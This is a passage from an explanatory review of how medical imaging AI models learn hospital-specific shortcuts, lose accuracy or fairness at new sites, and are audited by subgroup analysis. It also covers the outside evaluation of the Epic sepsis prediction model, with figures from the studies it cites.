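The new patients may be harder to diagnose. *Domain generalization in deep learning-based mass detection in mammography* (2022) separates differences in equipment from differences in the patients, such as their age, their breast density and the size of the masses. In *The Case for Local AI Development*, Terespolsky, Yassi and colleagues (2026) describe southern African miners, many of whom have silicosis, a lung disease caused by silica dust. Existing systems had AUCs above 0.90 for telling diseased lungs from normal ones, but the best system's AUC was 0.81 for finding tuberculosis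 among X-rays that also showed silicosis. Silicosis can hide or imitate tuberculosis on an X-ray, so the AUC could fall this far without any shortcut.

A model trained at the new hospital is a useful comparison for the imported one. If the local model does no better, the cases or their labels are probably difficult. If it does much better, the imported model has learned something that doesn't apply at the new hospital. To show that this is a shortcut, researchers have to change the suspected cue, or its link with the disease, and keep everything else the same.

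Technical details can affect test results as much as the choice of hospitals does. For networks trained on MIMIC X-rays and tested on CheXpert, Rafferty and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.501, and Ong Ly and colleagues reported one of 0.73. Both studies used data from the same two hospitals, so the choice of findings, the image processing or the training must account for much of the difference.

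### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. The table shows each model's AUC on patients held back from training.

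| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai, pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The Mount Sinai network's AUC fell by 0.085, from 0.802 to 0.717, when it was tested on NIH images. The NIH's own network reached only 0.750 on those images, so about 0.05 of the fall seems to come from harder images or worse labels, and about 0.03 from training elsewhere. The NIH network's AUC fell by 0.055 at Mount Sinai, but this understates the effect of training elsewhere, because the network scored 0.107 below Mount Sinai's own. These comparisons are rough because the training sets differed in size and labelling.

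The highest figure, 0.931, is an example of the AUC paradox that Tsue and colleagues later found in mammography. The network trained on both sources scored higher on the pooled test because it distinguished between the hospitals. Within each hospital, it was no better than the single-hospital networks, apart from a difference of 0.003 at Mount Sinai. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

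Part of that difference in prevalence was real, because most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines used for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labels also contributed, because the software for Mount Sinai counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sources used.

A separate network identified the hospital correctly for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal markers that show left and right were strong cues, but cropping them out would not have stopped a network from identifying the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

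To isolate the shortcut, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how those cases were divided between the hospitals. They divided the cases among the internal test patients the same way as in training.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, internal test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
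| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the internal test. The equipment and labelling method were the same in every row, so they can't explain this pattern. On the Indiana test, the network did worse as the hospital became a better predictor, but this trend is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. The 95% intervals for the top row (0.552 to 0.730) and the balanced row (0.645 to 0.819) overlap.

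The pooled network in the first experiment may have been the best of the three, with a badly inflated internal score, even though its AUC fell from 0.931 on internal tests to 0.815 in Indiana. The two networks each trained at a single hospital reached only 0.725 and 0.756 there.

Training and testing at one hospital doesn't avoid the problem either. A network correctly identified whether images came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department in all 6,254 test cases, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used portable machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand.

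### COVID-19 X-rays from separate collections

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) calls this "worst-case confounding". A network can score perfectly by recognising which collection an X-ray came from. Methods that weaken a partial link between source and disease don't work here, because the link is perfect.

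DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt networks that detect COVID-19 in X-rays. Their first dataset combined 408 images from an online collection, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 older images from the NIH. The second was meant to be fairer because the infected and uninfected patients came from the same region of Spain, but the images still came from two collections made at different times.

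| Training data | AUC, internal test | AUC, the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Online collection and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Two Spanish collections | 0.995 | 0.70 |

DeGrave and colleagues describe the first result as a loss of half the model's performance, which is about right if performance means the part of the AUC above 0.5. The Spanish data were no safer, even though both halves came from one region.

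The researchers then tested other explanations. Simpler networks, which have less capacity to learn complicated cues, showed a similar fall in performance. Differences in labeling could also have explained the fall, because X-rays chosen for scientific papers probably show obvious disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and included infected patients whose lungs might look normal. But performance still fell when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19.

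Heat maps highlighted left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. The researchers also trained generative networks to make uninfected patients' X-rays look like those of infected patients, and the reverse. The networks changed the whiteness of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but they also added or removed markers and altered the image borders.

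Editing the images gave stronger evidence that the diagnostic networks used these cues. In the published example, the researchers swapped the markers between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. The uninfected patient's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The infected patient's fell only from nearly 100% to about 99%, so that diagnosis did not depend on the marker alone. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had much less effect. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of an uninfected patient's image also raised the estimated probability.

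Some cues worked in both datasets. In each, position differed similarly between infected and uninfected patients, and networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. The AUC of 0.76 on patients from other hospitals may therefore partly reflect shortcuts too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of COVID-19, but they did not measure how much the shared cues contributed, so that conclusion is partly a guess.

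In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution supply images of both infected and uninfected patients. A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found that infected and uninfected patients' images differed in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists had assembled. It found neither difference in three collections that medical professionals had curated, including the Spanish COVID-19 collection. A cue that is absent from one collection can still appear when someone combines its images with images from elsewhere.

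### Extra cancer cases that made a model worse

Screening datasets contain few cancers, and one way to get more is to add cases from other collections. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*. They started with 5,997 exams from the breast screening programme of Newfoundland and Labrador, of which 149 were suspicious, and added abnormal cases from CMMD, a Chinese collection, and CBIS-DDSM, which contains digitised film mammograms. All the normal exams still came from Newfoundland and Labrador, so every image from the other two collections was positive.

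The test patients were the same throughout, and all came from the Canadian programme.

| Training data | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland and Labrador only | 0.737 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| With CMMD cases | 0.644 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| With CBIS-DDSM cases | 0.640 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| With both | 0.620 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

With the extra cases, the model missed 45% to 47% of the suspicious images instead of 34%. The test set had only about 30 suspicious exams, and the statistical tests treated the views of each exam as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. However, the AUC fell with every addition.

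Although all the images had gone through the same processing, a model using the same image features could identify their source with an average AUC of 0.9998. The researchers conclude that the extra cases had pushed the screening model towards recognising the source, but their results only partly support this. When they tested the models on sets that included outside abnormal cases, the AUCs were only about 0.65. A model that recognised the source should have done extremely well on these sets, because every outside image was positive.

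The outside cases may have hurt performance for simpler reasons. Most were obvious lesions, which may teach a model little about the subtle ones that screening has to find. Each training batch also contained a fixed number of positive images, so adding the large outside collections meant fewer local positives per batch. Repeating the experiment with normal exams from the same outside sources would show how much of the loss came from the imbalance between positive and normal exams in the outside data.

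Other evidence on combining sources is more favourable. *Domain generalization in deep learning-based mass detection in mammography* argues that training on data from several countries should make models fairer and help them work on new populations. The pneumonia network trained on data from two hospitals did at least as well in Indiana as the other networks. Pooling data is riskiest when the source of an image also predicts its label.

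### Hospital signatures in pathology slides

Pathology laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, which affects the colour and texture of the slides. Foundation models for pathology can pick up these differences even though they learn from very large numbers of slides. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, found that all ten public models they tested strongly encoded the medical centre. When a classifier built on these models got a cancer type wrong, the error could often be traced to images of other cancer types from the same centre. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the centre could be predicted with 93% to 99% accuracy for all but one of the models.

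*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also summarises a later study by Kömen and colleagues, which tested 20 models. None was fully robust, although models with more training data tended to do better (correlation 0.692). Even together, standardising the stain colours and correcting the models' representations did not eliminate the loss of performance between centres. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) reports that the signatures persist in newer models and that many studies still test on slides from a single institution.

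As with race, encoding the hospital doesn't prove that a diagnostic model uses it. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested use directly by changing how closely hospital and diagnosis were linked in the training data. They measured the link with Cramér's V,

V = √(χ² / *M*),

where *M* is the number of slides and χ² measures how far the counts for each combination of hospital and diagnosis differ from those expected if the two were unrelated. (This is the form for two hospitals and two diagnoses.) V is 0 when there is no link and 1 when the hospital determines the diagnosis. For the two skin clinics, χ² is 240 and V is √(240 / 2,000) = 0.35.

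The researchers trained classifiers on the output of six foundation models, at five values of V from 0 to 1, always with the same number of slides. The test slides came from the same two hospitals but had no link between hospital and diagnosis. Accuracy generally fell as V rose in training, so the classifiers were using the hospital to predict the diagnosis. This wasn't external validation, because the hospitals were not new, but removing the link from the test data was enough to expose the shortcut.

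The size of the problem varied between models. In telling two types of breast cancer apart, balanced accuracy averaged over the whole range of V was 89% with the CONCH model and 62% with KAIKO (guessing would give 50%). This average depends on a model's general ability as well as its resistance to the shortcut, so not all of the difference comes from the hospital cue.

Carretero and colleagues also tried ComBat, a common statistical correction that removes each hospital's typical shift from the models' output. It lowered the average in 34 of 48 comparisons and raised it in 14. The correction may remove useful information about the disease along with the differences between hospitals. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) instead trains ten existing models further, and uses a benchmark with slides from 34 centres to check whether their representations reflect the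 tissue more than the centre.

### Accuracy carries over better than fairness

A model can keep its overall AUC at a new hospital while its errors shift from one group of patients to another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues studied this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024). They used 3,456 networks trained on MIMIC chest X-rays, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four attributes (age, race, sex, and race and sex combined), six training methods, 12 settings per method and three random starts. They tested the networks on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

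The fairness gap was the difference between two groups in how often a model called sick patients healthy. On the MIMIC data, it was as large as 30 percentage points between age groups. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly, as measured by probes, tended to have larger gaps. The correlations were between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five combinations of task and attribute that the paper highlights. This is better evidence than a successful probe on a single model, but it doesn't show that the encoding caused the gap. In the acne experiment by Brown and colleagues, changing the encoding had no consistent effect on fairness.

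Networks with a high AUC on MIMIC data usually had a high AUC at other hospitals too. Whether fairness carried over depended on the task and attribute. For detecting fluid around the lungs, the gaps between age groups on MIMIC data were almost perfectly correlated with those at other hospitals (0.98). For detecting collapsed lung, the correlation for gaps between groups defined by both sex and race was −0.50, so networks that were fairer on MIMIC data tended to be less fair at other hospitals. The correlation was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations of task and attribute and weakly positive in another three.

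This can happen because a move to a new hospital doesn't affect every group equally. If *G* is the gap between women and men, and Δ is the change in each group's error rate, then

*G*<sub>new</sub> = *G*<sub>home</sub> + (Δ<sub>women</sub> − Δ<sub>men</sub>).

One network was trained on CheXpert to recognise X-rays with no disease. On CheXpert images, it wrongly called sick women and sick men healthy at almost the same rate. On MIMIC images, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men. The resulting gap between the sexes was 3.2 points, which the developer could not have predicted from the CheXpert results.

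Yang and colleagues then compared eight rules that a developer could use to choose a network without any data from the new hospital. They first discarded networks with a clearly lower AUC than the best ordinary one. Among the rest, choosing the network whose representation let a probe predict the patient's attribute least accurately led to smaller fairness gaps at other hospitals, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Of the training methods, adversarial training, which removes information about the attribute, gave the smallest average gap.

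A plausible reason is that a network with little information about age relies less on the link between age and disease, so a change in that link affects it less. The evidence for race is thinner, because only eight of the 42 comparisons involved race. All eight used CheXpert, the only outside collection that recorded race, and its data came from one hospital. The rule is also meant for developers who have no local data. The researchers measured how far each choice fell short of the fairest network at the new site, and a hospital with its own labelled cases could look for that network directly.

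### What a good result elsewhere can miss

Testing a model at a second hospital can't reveal that it relies on a cue that works at both hospitals. If both treat collapsed lungs with chest drains and use portable machines for their sickest patients, a model can rely on drains and portable images and keep its AUC at the second hospital. Zech and colleagues warn that such a model may generalise well and still be of little clinical use. Adding more hospitals helps only if their routines differ, so researchers still need to test for the cue directly, for example by measuring the model's performance separately on patients with and without drains.

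A model with a respectable AUC can still perform too poorly for a hospital to use. The pneumonia network trained on data from two hospitals had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana. With its threshold set to catch at least 95% of the pneumonia cases there, it also flagged 77% of the patients without pneumonia, and only 1.3% of the patients it flagged had the disease. The researchers chose that threshold using labels from Indiana, and a hospital installing the model might not have labels for its own patients. Across the study, predicted risks were often badly calibrated at a new site, even when the models ranked patients reasonably well.

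Most external validation is also retrospective. Researchers run the model on stored images after removing unsuitable ones, and compare its answers with diagnoses doctors have already made. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, left out X-rays of patients lying down, who are often the most seriously ill. A hospital can't choose its patients this way. Tests on stored images also don't measure whether a doctor would notice the model's warning, believe it or treat the patient differently because of it.

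## Error rates for separate groups of patients

A model that keeps its AUC at several hospitals can still fail one group of patients at all of them, because a small group has little weight in an overall score. Suppose a test includes 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 are sick, and 50 of the sick patients belong to a small group. A model that misses 10% of the sick patients in every group misses 100 in total. If it missed 60% of those 50 and still 10% of the other 950, it would miss 30 + 95 = 125. Its overall false negative rate would rise only from 10% to 12.5%, and its accuracy would fall by a quarter of a percentage point.

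Subgroup analysis, which calculates error rates for each group separately, would reveal this failure. The results depend on the groups, error rates and threshold the auditor chooses, and on the number of patients in each group.

### Groups, error rates and thresholds

Most audits compare patients by sex or race, and sometimes by age, according to Petersen, Dawood and López-Pérez (2025), in *Bias and Fairness in Medical Imaging*. An auditor can also use clinical features, such as disease severity or whether the patient has already been treated. Combinations of these characteristics matter too. *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* cites a model for predicting heart failure from ECGs that performed acceptably overall but showed disparities among younger Black patients. Separate comparisons by age and by race could have made that problem look smaller than it was.

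The choice of error rate depends on how the hospital will use the answer. *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* points out that a false negative can delay treatment, while a false positive can cause anxiety and unnecessary tests.

A group's AUC measures how well the model ranks that group's patients, but decisions about patients depend on a threshold, which is usually the same for every group. Suppose that in one group, scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for healthy patients and 1.5 for sick patients, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. In a second group, every score is 0.5 lower. The AUC is 0.86 in both groups, but with a shared threshold of 0.75, the model misses 23% of sick patients in the first group and 40% in the second. It wrongly flags 23% of healthy patients in the first group and 11% in the second.

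*(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* (Meissen, Breuer and colleagues, 2024) argues against relying on a separate AUC for each group. It proposes subgroup-AUROC, which uses the true positive rate over all patients and the false positive rate over one group at every possible threshold. A group whose healthy patients have unusually high scores gets a lower value, even if the model ranks the patients within that group well.

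### Sample sizes and gaps that arise by chance

Suppose a model misses 4 of 20 sick patients in one group and 100 of 500 in another. The false negative rate is 20% in both groups, but the 95% interval is 8% to 42% for the first and 17% to 24% for the second. Twenty sick patients are too few to tell a good model from one that misses two in five.

Comparing groups takes even more patients. If a model's actual false negative rate is 20% in one group and 30% in another, an auditor needs about 290 sick patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 5% of patients have the disease, the auditor would need to test about 5,800 patients per group. AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site, describes a test of pneumonia models with 250 sick and 250 healthy patients of each sex, in which the models performed better for men. Even in a test this large and carefully balanced,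 with false negative rates near 20%, a gap between the sexes would have to be about 7 points to reach statistical significance.

Measured error rates will differ between groups even if the model works equally well for every group. If two groups have the same underlying false negative rate of 20%, the rates measured on 20 sick patients from each will differ by about 10 percentage points on average. With 500 sick patients from each, the average difference falls to about 2 points. The gap between the best and worst groups grows as more groups are compared.

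Hospitals also X-ray some patients many times, and ten images of one patient contain less information than one image each of ten patients. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) estimated how large a gap between groups could arise by chance. They repeatedly drew random samples of patients and included all of each patient's images. For false positive rates, the chance gaps were typically 2.1 times as large as when they treated every image as independent. An auditor who treats images as independent will therefore report too many disparities.

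Dividing patients more finely makes comparisons fairer but less sensitive. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared race groups within each hospital, an AUC gap typically had to exceed 0.066 to be significant, even before correction for multiple tests. When they also matched the direction of the X-ray beam and the patients' ages, it had to exceed 0.143.

### Underdiagnosis in chest X-ray models

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms* (Seyyed-Kalantari et al., 2021) examined how often chest X-ray models classified sick patients as having "no finding". If a triage system makes this error, the patient may wait longer for a doctor to read the image. The error was more common for patients who were female, young, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes an audit tool, notes that the rates were highest for patients in several of these groups at once,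 even where the overall AUC exceeded 0.90.

Lotfinia and colleagues summarise the main objections. Bernhardt and colleagues argued that the groups' error rates are hard to compare because the groups differed in disease rates and label accuracy. Mukherjee and colleagues argued that researchers must account for other differences between groups before attributing a gap to race or sex. Some of the gaps shrank when Glocker and colleagues resampled the test patients to balance race, age and disease rates. Lotter reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting separate thresholds for X-rays taken from the front and from the back.

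These objections are about what causes the gap. A patient the model misses is worse off whether the cause is race, age or the direction of the beam, but the remedy may depend on the cause.

Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether such gaps come from poor ranking or from the shared threshold. They trained a simple classifier on the representations of each of nine existing image networks for each of 13 findings, 117 models in total. They set every threshold to catch 80% of positive cases in the validation data. The table compares White, Black, Asian and Hispanic patients in the two collections that record race. Each gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group values, and the false positive gaps are in percentage points.

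| Measure | Both hospitals pooled | MIMIC | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median AUC gap | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median AUC gap expected by chance | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Models with a significant AUC gap | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Median false positive gap | 21 | 12 | 6 |
| Median false positive gap expected by chance | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Models with a significant false positive gap | 117 | 107 | 54 |

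Pooling the hospitals made the racial gaps look larger. All the Hispanic test patients came from MIMIC and most of the Asian ones from CheXpert, so comparing the two groups partly meant comparing hospitals. Within each hospital, the false positive gaps were smaller but still too large to be explained by chance in many models. The same pattern held for another 299 models, including some built on networks trained with equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category.

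The absence of significant AUC gaps is weaker evidence. In MIMIC, a gap typically had to exceed 0.082 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a real gap of 0.05. False negative rates didn't differ significantly by race in either hospital, but they are less precise because they are calculated from sick patients, who are far fewer than healthy ones for most findings. The 13 findings did not include "no finding", the label used in the 2021 study. For that label, Sutariya and Petersen found the same pattern in MIMIC with a single model. The share of sick patients the model wrongly called healthy differed by race, but the AUC did not differ significantly.

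A shared threshold does not always harm the same groups. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect enlarged hearts in CheXpert X-rays. It missed 40% of the cases in Black patients and 57% in White patients, but among patients without an enlarged heart, it wrongly flagged 11% of Black patients and 6% of White patients. The AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.86 and 0.85. An auditor would conclude that the model favoured Black patients from the missed cases alone, but White patients from the false alarms alone.

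If a model ranks patients equally well in every group, setting a separate threshold for each group can make the error rates more similar without retraining. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining this first, though they did not test it as a remedy. Meissen and colleagues point out that a hospital may not know which group a patient belongs to. Overlapping groups also require more thresholds, with fewer patients available to set each one.

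### Skin tone

The ranking itself may be worse for patients with some skin tones. Alluhaibi (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, cites a meta-analysis with an AUC of 0.89 for Fitzpatrick skin types I to III, the lighter types, and 0.82 for types IV to VI. According to *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, models that outline lesions instead of diagnosing them were also markedly less accurate on dark skin in one study.

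Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight models that classify lesions as malignant or benign and found no significant difference by skin type in any measure. An AUC gap typically had to exceed 0.074 to be significant, so this result is consistent with the gap of 0.07 in the meta-analysis. Their test data had 2,394 images of skin types I and II but only 689 of types V and VI. One of the two collections in the test data, Diverse Dermatology Images, was created to include more dark skin but contains only 656 images.

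It is also uncertain which group each patient belongs to. The Fitzpatrick scale was not designed as a general measure of skin tone, and Alluhaibi notes that researchers have questioned its validity and repeatability. If annotators place some patients in the wrong group, the two groups become more alike and a real gap in error rates looks smaller.

### Patients without a chest drain

The groups with the worst results may not correspond to any recorded attribute. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures*, studied labels that combine clinically different cases. "Pneumothorax", for example, covers both untreated patients and patients who already have a chest drain. A pneumothorax model had an AUC of 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Its overall AUC of 0.87 mostly reflected the treated patients, who were the majority.

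This comparison is more informative about a shortcut than one by sex or race, because the groups differ in the suspected cue. It still doesn't isolate the cue, because doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal without a drain, and small ones are harder to see. Wrong labels could also contribute to the difference in error rates, since Oakden-Rayner's earlier re-reading found the pneumothorax label less reliable in images without a drain. Editing a drain out of an image, or adding one, would separate the drain's effect from these other explanations.

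### Automatic searches for failing groups

Someone had to think of chest drains and record them before anyone could compare the two groups. Bissoto and colleagues tested a method that doesn't need such records to look for groups. It combines the diagnostic model's scores with representations from a separate network trained on everyday photographs and their captions, then uses a clustering algorithm to group similar cases. The researchers formed the groups on one set of X-rays and measured the error rates on another, because groups selected for their errors would show high error rates on the same data by chance alone.

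The researchers first added two cues to the X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, and the method separated all four combinations. These cues were deliberately strong, so the test is only weak evidence that the method would detect subtler ones. In the unaltered X-rays, the method found 15 groups for the model that detects enlarged hearts. The table shows some of these groups, with the recorded characteristics that best described each.

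| Group | False negative rate | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 53% | 6% | 0.86 |
| High scores from the model | 2% | 98% | 0.67 |
| Men with a high body-mass index | 90% | 5% | 0.77 |
| Tubes or other devices, first group | 61% | 4% | 0.87 |
| Tubes or other devices, second group | 85% | 2% | 0.82 |
| Pacemakers and high scores | 23% | 24% | 0.87 |

The false negative rates of the 15 groups ranged from 2% to 90%, compared with 40% to 61% for groups based on recorded attributes. But the range is wider partly because the method uses the model's scores to form the groups. If an auditor sorts patients by score, the high-scoring group will have few missed cases and many false alarms, even if the model treats everyone equally. The AUC also tends to be lower in a group whose scores are similar. A fairer comparison would use groups formed without the scores.

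Searching many groups also produces false alarms. Comparing three error rates in each of 15 groups takes 45 tests. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below the usual threshold of p = 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%. Bissoto and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the p-value threshold for each test as the number of tests grows. After the correction, 7 of the 15 groups still had a false negative rate significantly different from that of the remaining patients.

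A statistically real group may still have no clear meaning. The two groups with devices had similar recorded characteristics, but their false negative rates differed by 24 points, and the researchers couldn't explain why. When they replaced the general network with one trained on biomedical images, they found gaps of similar size but different groups, four of which were linked to lung diseases. The groups therefore depend on the network used to find them as well as on the model under test. Bissoto and colleagues recommend that an expert examine the images in an unexplained group and that the hospital refer its patients to a specialist in the meantime.

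They also retrained the model to do better on the group with many pacemakers. Its balanced accuracy on X-rays with a known pacemaker rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, but only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

### The medical algorithmic audit

There are too many possible patient groups to examine them all, so an auditor needs a way to choose. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) starts from the harm an error could do. In the first step, scoping, the auditors define the system's intended use and the harms they want to prevent. They then map the parts of the system and the clinical work around it, and list how each could fail. Next, they collect existing evidence, such as descriptions of the training data and earlier test results.

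Testing comes only after this preparation and combines three approaches. In exploratory error analysis, people with clinical knowledge look for patterns in the system's mistakes. Subgroup testing measures error rates in groups for which the mapping or the error analysis has given auditors reason to suspect a problem. In adversarial testing, the auditors deliberately try to make the system fail. Afterwards, they weigh the risks, decide how to reduce them, and plan how to monitor the system in use. Liu and colleagues want developers and hospitals to share responsibility for this work.

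Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) audited a system that detects hip fractures in emergency department X-rays and found two problems that its high AUC did not show. The AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists, and it was still 0.980 on patients from another hospital. At that hospital, however, the threshold chosen in advance no longer gave the intended balance between missed fractures and false alarms. The system also made more errors in patients with abnormal bones, such as bones deformed by Paget's disease.

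A hospital could correct the first problem by adjusting the threshold using data from its own patients. It can't correct the second this way because too few patients have Paget's disease to provide many test cases. Statistical tests would probably have missed this group, but a radiologist who looked through the errors could recognise what the patients had in common. The hospital can then tell staff not to rely on the system for these patients.

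### Unequal errors without a shortcut

The Paget's result could occur without a shortcut, because a fracture may be harder to detect in deformed bone. Brown and colleagues' acne model also had unequal error rates across ages without clear evidence of a shortcut. Biased labels can produce a gap too, by making correct answers for one group count as errors.

Scarce training data are another possible cause. Meissen and colleagues trained models to recognise healthy chest X-rays and flag anything unusual, varying each group's share of the training data while keeping the total constant. Performance for a group rose almost linearly with its share (correlations of 0.98 for sex, 0.97 for age and 0.68 for race). Even with equal shares, the models did better on men than on women in all three datasets. Adding women's X-rays would help, but the gap that remains at equal shares must have another cause.

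Even a model with no such faults cannot satisfy every definition of fairness if a disease is more common in one group. Calibration requires a given score to mean the same chance of disease in every group. Take the two skin clinics, where 400 of 1,000 patients at clinic A and 100 of 1,000 at clinic B have cancer. Suppose that a model gives each patient either a high or a low score, and that at both clinics 80% of patients with cancer and 20% of those without it have a high score. The error rates are equal, but a high score means different things:

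- At clinic A, 320 patients with cancer and 120 without it have a high score, so the chance of cancer is 73%.
- At clinic B, the figures are 80 and 180, so the chance is 31%.

For a high score to mean 73% at clinic B as well, without missing more cancers, only 30 of its 900 patients without cancer could have one. The false positive rate would then be 3.3% there and 20% at clinic A. The general relation is

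FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR),

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, *p* is the share of patients who are sick, and PPV is the share of flagged patients who are sick. If *p* differs between two groups and an imperfect model flags some sick patients in each, FPR, FNR and PPV can't all be the same in both.

An audit can measure this conflict, but someone has to decide which difference matters more. *KAISEN* reports several fairness measures together and leaves that decision to the hospital. A hospital using a cancer test might accept more false alarms in one group so that cancers are missed at the same rate in both groups. If the next step is a risky operation, it may matter more that a high score means the same chance of cancer in both groups.

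## Observation of systems in clinical use

Stored cases are usually easier for a model than live ones. In a hospital, the model has to score whoever arrives, using whatever the staff have recorded so far.

Stored records can misstate when a result became available. If a nurse draws blood at 8:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 9:15, but the database files it under 8:00, a test on stored records lets the model use the result 75 minutes too early. Staff also react to a model's output. A doctor may treat a patient because of an alert, which changes the outcome the model was predicting, or may stop reading alerts because most of them have been wrong.

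### From silent trial to monitoring

Baydili and colleagues argue that a system needs prospective validation on consecutive patients, studies of how staff use it and whether it affects care, and surveillance after deployment. A hospital can begin with a silent trial, in which the model runs on live data but its output is hidden from the staff treating the patients. This shows whether the model depends on carefully selected cases or on results that arrive too late. The hidden alerts can't influence treatment, but the trial also can't show how staff would respond to them.

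Researchers plan a prospective study before the patients arrive, so they can't pick favourable cases or the best threshold afterwards. If staff see the model's output, the study can also measure how often they act on it and how much work it creates. But the output may then affect the diagnoses that the researchers use to judge the model.

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to care with or without the system. Because the groups are alike on average, a clear difference in outcomes probably comes from the system and how staff use it, not from sicker patients in one group. Continued monitoring after the hospital adopts the system can catch a shortcut that worked throughout the earlier studies and then failed, for example because the hospital replaced the scanner whose images the model had learned to recognise.

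### The outside evaluation of the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) attributes a third of US hospital deaths to sepsis and describes early treatment as key to survival. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which released a model in 2018 that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

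In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published an outside evaluation of Epic's sepsis prediction tool, based on 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. The tool's AUC was 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%), even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. The number of missed cases comes from *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, an account by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which supported the research. About 6,900 stays had an alert, and 843 of those (12%) involved sepsis. Staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to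 each patient's first alert.

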